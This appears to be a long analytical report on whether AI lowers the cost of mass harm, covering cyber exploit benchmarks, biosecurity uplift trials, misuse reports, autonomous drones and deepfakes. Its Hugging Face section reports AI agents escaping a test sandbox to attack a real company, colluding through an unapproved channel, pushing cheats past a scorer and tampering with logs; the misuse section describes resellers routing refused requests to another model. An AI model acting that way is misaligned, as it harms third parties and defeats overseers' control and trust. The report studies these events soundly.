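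Anthropic's tests show how abrupt the change was. In one, researchers gave models flaws in the Firefox browser that had since been fixed and counted how often each model could write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to attack. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. In another test, researchers had models attack about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash a model caused at each one, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Two earlier models each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the lowest two tiers, one at tier 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the lowest two tiers, roughly double the earlier count, and ten at tier 5.

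Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy, as one would expect if steady gains were adding up across a chain of steps.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, similarly found that Mythos Preview was not far ahead of its rivals on single tasks. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reported that it completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" challenges, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its lead was larger in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos Preview was also the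 first model to finish the simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts.

These figures allow a rough check of the model. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that an attempt ended at the first failure. An average of 16 steps would then imply a 95.3% chance of success at each step, and an average of 22 would imply 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22% of its attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%. They actually finished none of ten and three of ten. Both results are lower than predicted, which could happen if a few late steps were much harder than the rest, but ten attempts are too few to tell. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

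That later version was not a new product, so a rule that required tests only when a company launched a new model might have missed the improvement.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview also broke the underlying trend. AISI tracks how long an expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months (growing about 2.8 times a year), and in February 2026 every 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year). Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tests also had too few hard tasks to measure much further progress, since only six took an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

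The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks people have oversold Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejects the common belief that it finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks for the public's trust without releasing details. He may be right about finding flaws, since published comparisons between developers' models are limited. The results from AISI, which does not sell Mythos, concern a different ability, that of carrying a long attack through to the end.

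AISI itself raised a more serious caveat. Its simulated networks had no defenders watching them, lacked security tools that many companies use, and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so a model could retry failed attacks without consequence. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given access, but that nobody could say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

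### Why Anthropic held the model back, and what defenders did with it

Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they worried most about the model's ability to combine separate pieces into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a working exploit in the morning. This is some evidence that the model lets less skilled people do expert work, but engineers at a leading AI company are not typical novices, and nobody ran a control group.

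Anthropic gave access to defenders instead. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. An update to *Project Glasswing* reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22.

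In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The estimate doesn't predict that such an attack will happen. Harm could reach this scale because a great many people depend on the same few programs, and one flaw can expose all of them.

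Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes came slowly. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 issues, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these serious issues and confirmed more than 90% as real. Still, a person has to spend time checking each report, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The security company VulnCheck described one batch that included three false positives, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability. It also noted that a real flaw may be in a part of a program that no attacker can reach. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* describes repair as the bottleneck, one that existed before AI.

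Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits before most users had installed the patch. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic also admitted that it had no safeguards both strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to let defenders work, and that it knew of no one else who did. By October it had replaced the single program with three levels of access for qualified security professionals. It had also released successors to Mythos Preview, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the models that the Commerce Department forced offline in June.

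These numbers all measure capability, not harm to victims. They cover exploits in a laboratory, steps in a simulation, and flaws that had sat in software for years before a model found them (27 years for one in the operating system OpenBSD). A rise in damage might also be hard to see at first. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, but says this is hard to estimate. An extra $10 billion, ten times California's threshold for a catastrophe, would raise the total by 2%, which is probably well within the margin of error.

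### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get the answers to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

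OpenAI published a 37-page account in August. On the same day, two independent groups, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models) and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. Two METR employees and one from Redwood had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the text reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the analysis, but the investigators stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

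In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, shared information over one week through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

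Assuming that agents work independently is most misleading when a step is hard but its solution can be shared. Suppose each agent has only a 1% chance of getting past such a step. If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1200, or more than 99.99%. Once that agent shares the solution, the step is easy for all of them. A hard step therefore limits a large group of communicating agents much less than it limits one person, unless the obstacle is something physical that agents cannot copy.

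The incident is better evidence of capability than AISI's simulations, because Hugging Face was a working company with its own security. The known damage was much smaller than that capability might suggest. The agents were trying to get test answers, and both companies had to spend time investigating and repairing. The danger was still not small, because the agents' aim had little to do with how far they could get. Nobody at OpenAI intended the incident, so it is not a case of a few people harming many. It is closer to Bostrom's accidents than to his easy nukes, and a law aimed at malicious users would not have applied to it.

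The people involved drew different lessons. METR urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious investigated more deeply, including why the models acted as they did. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he argues that no company working in secret will solve AI safety, and that every defender needs broad access to AI. He had some reason to think so, since Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* reports that the response to the attack relied on GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because of limitations on frontier models.

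### The weaknesses in cryptography

Harm could also rise suddenly without any chain of steps. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A single idea for solving one of these problems quickly can break a method that millions of products use.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company, working independently, to weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These are flaws in the underlying mathematics, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the "post-quantum" standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.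 The companies do not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public.

They have told the US government, limited access to the findings and kept their methods private. Both had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

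Since the companies have not named the algorithms, outsiders cannot judge how bad the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent. On December 2, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, wrote that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two notices may be compatible, because a weakness that nobody can use this year is still serious for a ministry that must keep its secrets for thirty years.

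Nobody has reported any damage from these weaknesses. If damage comes, it could be sudden and hard to notice. Spies can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once they have a method, so a single discovery could expose years of correspondence in a few weeks. The spies would have no reason to announce it. A software flaw usually affects one product, which its maker can patch, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every product that uses it and the products they communicate with.

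So far the case fits the first premise of the argument for binding law better than the third. The companies found the weaknesses before anyone is known to have used them, and promptly told the government. But this careful handling covers only the two companies that chose it. They acknowledged this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is their main argument for everyone else to change systems quickly.

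### How fast the models are improving

The warning defenders get depends partly on how fast AI improves, and that pace seems to have risen. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

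The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. He also notes that the evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

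Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. This is awkward for both sides of the argument about self-governance, because Anthropic let outsiders in when, as far as is known, no law required it to, but then decided how much of what they saw the public could read.

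Anthropic's safety framework has a capability threshold for this kind of acceleration. A company meets it when AI's contribution to research leads it to "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in a securities filing on November 10. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had said in a safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

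The experts closest to the data do not agree on when the line was crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated from the private version's own figures that it was 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but think it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned the other way, according to Zinner. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

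Doubling the pace of progress makes the climb in the first column of the table twice as fast, but does not itself create a jump. The rush of completed attacks comes sooner and is shorter. Defenders also get a shorter head start. Rivals that would have needed 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview at the old pace would need 3 to 6 if they all doubled their speed, or about 4 to 9 if the speedup for the industry as a whole is closer to 1.4 times. As far as anyone knows, volunteers who maintain open-source software have not doubled their speed, though models that write patches may help.

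### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The best-developed case against expecting a sudden rise in harm is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through institutions that have time to adjust. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

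Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages of progress in AI: methods advance fastest, useful products follow more slowly, and adoption by people and organizations is slower still. Factories needed about forty years to get much out of electricity because their owners had to reorganize the buildings and the work around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. On this view, a leap in a laboratory's test scores is a poor guide to when it will affect the wider world. METR's estimate does not contradict this view, because it concerns progress inside one company.

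The events of 2026 support part of this. None of the three episodes caused mass harm, although each involved abilities that would have sounded alarming a year earlier. AISI also declined to extend its results to well-defended networks, which fits the essay's warning that tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

But slow adoption protects people only if attackers are slow as well. Criminals can use a new tool without the staff training, regulatory requirements and fear of lawsuits that slow down a hospital. At Hugging Face the agents went from a benchmark to an intrusion within days. Meanwhile, defenders faced the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and thousands of known flaws stayed open because organizations could not check and repair them fast enough. Slow adoption may therefore increase the danger in cybersecurity for a while.

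Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders can use the same tools and have the advantage of searching their own systems first. Project Glasswing is close to a textbook example of this. Carlini and colleagues agree about the long run. They recall that people once feared "fuzzers", programs that look for bugs by feeding software random input, and that fuzzers became a standard tool of defense. They expect language models to follow the same course, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". It is unclear how long the transition will last or what will happen during it, but the slow patching suggests that it will not be short.

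The essay's third argument is that resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, is a better goal than keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions will fail as capable models become cheaper to build, and that in the meantime the restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They also doubt that a model can recognize misuse, since a request for a persuasive email looks the same from a marketer as from a fraudster. They would therefore put the main defenses elsewhere, in places like email filters and browsers. They favor some legal requirements, such as incident reporting, and object mainly to measures like licensing that try to control who may have the technology.

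Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model is evidence against restricting models, since restrictions meant for attackers seem to have hampered the victim. So is Anthropic's admission in June that nobody knew how to build safeguards precise enough to tell attackers from defenders. But Project Glasswing worked as a defense only because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started working on the same flaws on the same day as the people trying to fix them. The restriction gave Glasswing's partners time, which they were supposed to use to build resilience.

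The same is true of cryptography. Cryptographers have a safe replacement because they spent years preparing for quantum computers that did not yet exist, which is resilience in the essay's sense. But most of the internet has not fully adopted the replacement, and until it does, the internet's safety depends partly on two companies keeping their methods secret and on nobody else working them out.

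## Has AI made weapons of mass harm cheaper to design and build?

Software can carry out every step of a computer intrusion, but not every step of a biological or chemical attack. For those, someone has to want to commit the attack, find or invent a design, get materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. If AI helps with most of these steps but one stays just as hard, few more attacks will succeed. Much of the dispute is about whether the laboratory work is that step, and whether it will stay hard.

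AI does little to create the intent to cause mass harm. Several states probably already have active biological and chemical weapons programs, according to a US intelligence assessment cited by Anthropic. But AI might change which of the people who want to do harm are able to do it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that terrorists could use AI systems like mercenaries and become far more destructive.

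Design happens largely on a computer, so AI can help with it most directly. AI can also help a buyer find materials, but sellers can refuse, and many companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. In the laboratory, AI can explain a procedure, suggest why it failed and increasingly run automated equipment. Delivery is the step with the least public evidence, and researchers have good reason not to test it.

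### Early studies of design and planning

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. The experiment showed that designing such molecules had become quick. It did not show that a lack of designs had been holding anyone back, since anyone seeking a chemical weapon could already read about known ones.

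In a study published in 2024, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked 36 people, including experts, students and novices, to plan a large biological attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had an AI model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to help, and they are now about three years old.

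Written tests gave more alarming results in 2025. The Virology Capabilities Test contains practical questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. One reason was a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts that novices who had the model did notably better. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met its capability threshold for such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It added the safeguards as a precaution, though no law required them. They included tighter security against theft of the model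 and classifiers, separate AI filters that block dangerous conversations. The evidence was thin, since uplift trials at the time had as few as 8 to 10 participants and the novices produced only plans.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

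For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The AI models ran without their safety filters. The graders did not know which group each sample came from.

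The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. The team had made assumptions about this number when planning the trial, and a separate survey had asked experts and experienced forecasters to predict it.

| Completed the three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
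| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The AI group did slightly worse, but nine completions in all are too few to conclude much. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate about three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

AI appears more helpful when the tasks are considered separately. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

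Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.6). If gains of that size had compounded over three independent tasks, AI would have nearly tripled the completion rate, but the completion counts, four against five, show no such increase.

A member of the trial team wrote for METR that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a much larger effect, with AI making novices five times as likely to succeed. The expected increase in outbreaks is probably smaller because some of the danger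 comes from laboratory accidents and trained people, which a trial with novices doesn't measure.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Models of the same generation looked far more useful for tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

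*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the scores behind the multiplier as 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The written and multiple-choice results also came from only ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it.

Part of the disagreement with the laboratory trial is about tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A written test does not require a steady hand or the ability to recognize unhealthy cells. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

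Novices also have trouble getting good answers out of a model. Experts write benchmark questions and supply the right technical terms, but a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use may not have helped much.

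Some of the AI advice was wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing materials, a step that takes no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so poor bench skills looked like the main obstacle.

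But many of the 56 had ordered several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than 12 in 56, or 21%. If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well are likely to be better at the rest of the work too.

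Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This weakens the Active Site result as evidence about current AI, though only a new laboratory trial could show by how much. Such trials are slow. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. That works if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which the maker of an open-weight model cannot do.

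A trial may understate what a determined person could do with more time or better tools, but it may also overstate what that person could do. The Active Site participants had a stocked laboratory, did not need to work in secret, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show that a novice could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

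### How much does laboratory skill protect people?

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past weapons programs had struggled even with money, scientists and written instructions. Much of the necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together for years and did not transfer easily to new people or places. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, an often-cited example, had plenty of money and trained scientists. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. An AI system that gives a correct procedure would not obviously have solved these problems.

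Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. About 7,500 students a year, some still in high school, take part in a competition to engineer biological systems. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to harm do not require that skill.

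The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. That supports Jia and colleagues. But very few people in either group had completed all three core tasks after eight weeks, even though the tasks were simplified and separate. Basic skills may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine, which is closer to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described.

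In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than Jia and colleagues, arguing that models can already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon and that better benchmarks may not be enough to prevent it. Their examples are good evidence about the quality of the guidance, but not about whether users can follow it, and in the summer of 2025 most novices could not.

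Machines may eventually take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), eight AI models working as agents matched or beat human experts on practical molecular biology tasks, such as programming a laboratory robot. The researchers also checked one task's results in a real laboratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn ordinary-language requests into experiments. Its users need less expertise, but people built it, restocked it and dealt with equipment failures. Its demonstrations did not involve working with living cells. A laboratory like this requires skill from its operator rather than its customers, which may make misuse easier but also gives regulators an operator to hold responsible.

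Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They also have less to learn. If that is right, studies that find little risk from novices could miss the danger entirely. But it would also mean that AI makes fewer people dangerous than the phrase "anyone with a chatbot" suggests, and many of them work in places that can check on them.

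### What developers report about current models

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as meeting the threshold that it could not rule out for Opus 4. It judged that Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of the current 5.2, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of a higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards.

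The dispute is now over the higher threshold. Anthropic called its conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In a review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run larger studies with people and commission independent risk assessments. A commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the company narrowed the threshold to cover only a model that substitutes for scarce experts, leaving out other ways it might help produce a new weapon.

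Reflection, another AI developer, reached the more reassuring conclusion that neither its Beam model nor Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, gives novices material uplift. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan a dangerous laboratory project, each relying entirely on one of the two models. The trial is poorly suited to supporting that conclusion because every participant had an AI model, leaving no group without one for comparison. One unusual result also strongly affected the figures, and nobody carried out the plans. The trial is more relevant to whether Beam adds to the danger from a model people can already download, but it is too small to settle much even on that narrower question.

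Safeguards can also have gaps that nobody notices. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed that its weapons classifiers had not been running on chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, which shows that Anthropic was wrong during that time about where its protection applied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious item in the report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". The gap does not show that any contractor sought a weapon.

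### Evidence of attempted misuse

Tests measure what people could do with AI, but not whether anyone is trying. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence on this question for biological weapons, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The report describes five cases in which working scientists used Anthropic's models for research that could support a weapons program. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

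In one case a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The requests came through a service that resold access to Anthropic's models to researchers in places where Anthropic does not operate. Its operators wrote software to send refused questions to a competitor's model. After Anthropic banned their accounts, they regained access within days. In another case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models because the safeguards blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that this researcher got mostly clerical help.

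The classifiers largely let the other three projects through. One user had a more capable model, Opus 5, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and research on weakening a virus or developing a painkiller can look the same whether the aim is medical or military. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot tell such users apart, and that companies should reserve the most advanced biological abilities for people whose identity and institution they have checked.

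Anthropic found suspicious research and deliberate evasion by users of its models, which it described as evidence of interest by state actors of concern, not of an imminent attack. In 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) went further than these cases support when it reported that Anthropic had admitted that "threat actors" used its models to try to develop bioweapons. It also reported that this admission had added to calls for Washington to act.

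The five cases are closer to the older problem of state weapons programs, which already have laboratories and trained staff. None resembles the lone amateur of the "easy nukes" scenario. But the reseller case clearly illustrates the coverage problem with self-governance. Anthropic's filter worked, but the customer's question then went to a company with a more permissive filter. An American law would close that route only if it applied to the other company.

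### Cheap autonomous weapons

Small drones can be built from cheap, legal parts without a laboratory. The need for a pilot for each drone has limited attackers, but if software chooses the targets and decides when to strike, one person can launch as many drones as they can buy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues argued in 2018 that this makes such drones potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, had objected that defenders would develop countermeasures and that terrorists would struggle to obtain such weapons and coordinate them in large numbers.

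Anthropic's September report describes a small team of freelancers in Russia who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A small AI model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the swarm in combat.

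In another case, a group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance for missiles and rockets. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had simulation tools that worked without Claude. Both groups knew their hardware before they used AI, so the cases show AI replacing programmers rather than turning complete beginners into weapons makers.

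California's definition of catastrophic risk would probably cover neither, because the weapons it lists do not include drones or rockets, and the model on the Russian drones was small.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they decided to start drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Even a binding treaty would apply to states, so it would restrain a freelance team only if the team's government passed a law and enforced it.

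## Could fabricated evidence destroy shared trust?

In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) pointed out that making realistic fake recordings takes software and know-how rather than a scarce material like plutonium, and they expected the ability to spread quickly. At the time, a *New York Times* reporter had needed 1,861 photographs of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to put his face on Pratt's body, and the result was only half convincing. Today's video generators need little more than a typed description.

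Fabricated evidence could threaten trust in at least three ways. Viewers may believe a fake, they may stop believing genuine recordings, or a guilty person may exploit that doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron named this last benefit to the guilty the liar's dividend. Reducing one of these harms can make another worse, because people who have learned to suspect video fall for fewer fakes but are easier to persuade that a genuine recording is fake.

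### Why people trust recordings

The philosopher Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings keep spoken testimony honest. Sometimes they correct it directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks the mere possibility that a recording exists matters even more, because witnesses who know that a phone might have captured the event have a reason to be careful and truthful, which gives everyone else a reason to trust them.

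Rini's main fear is therefore a series of public disputes in which people can deny a recording that should have settled the matter, rather than people believing fakes. After each dispute, people would doubt the next recording a little sooner. Eventually, a video would have about as much authority as a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it. Rini admits that these predictions are speculative.

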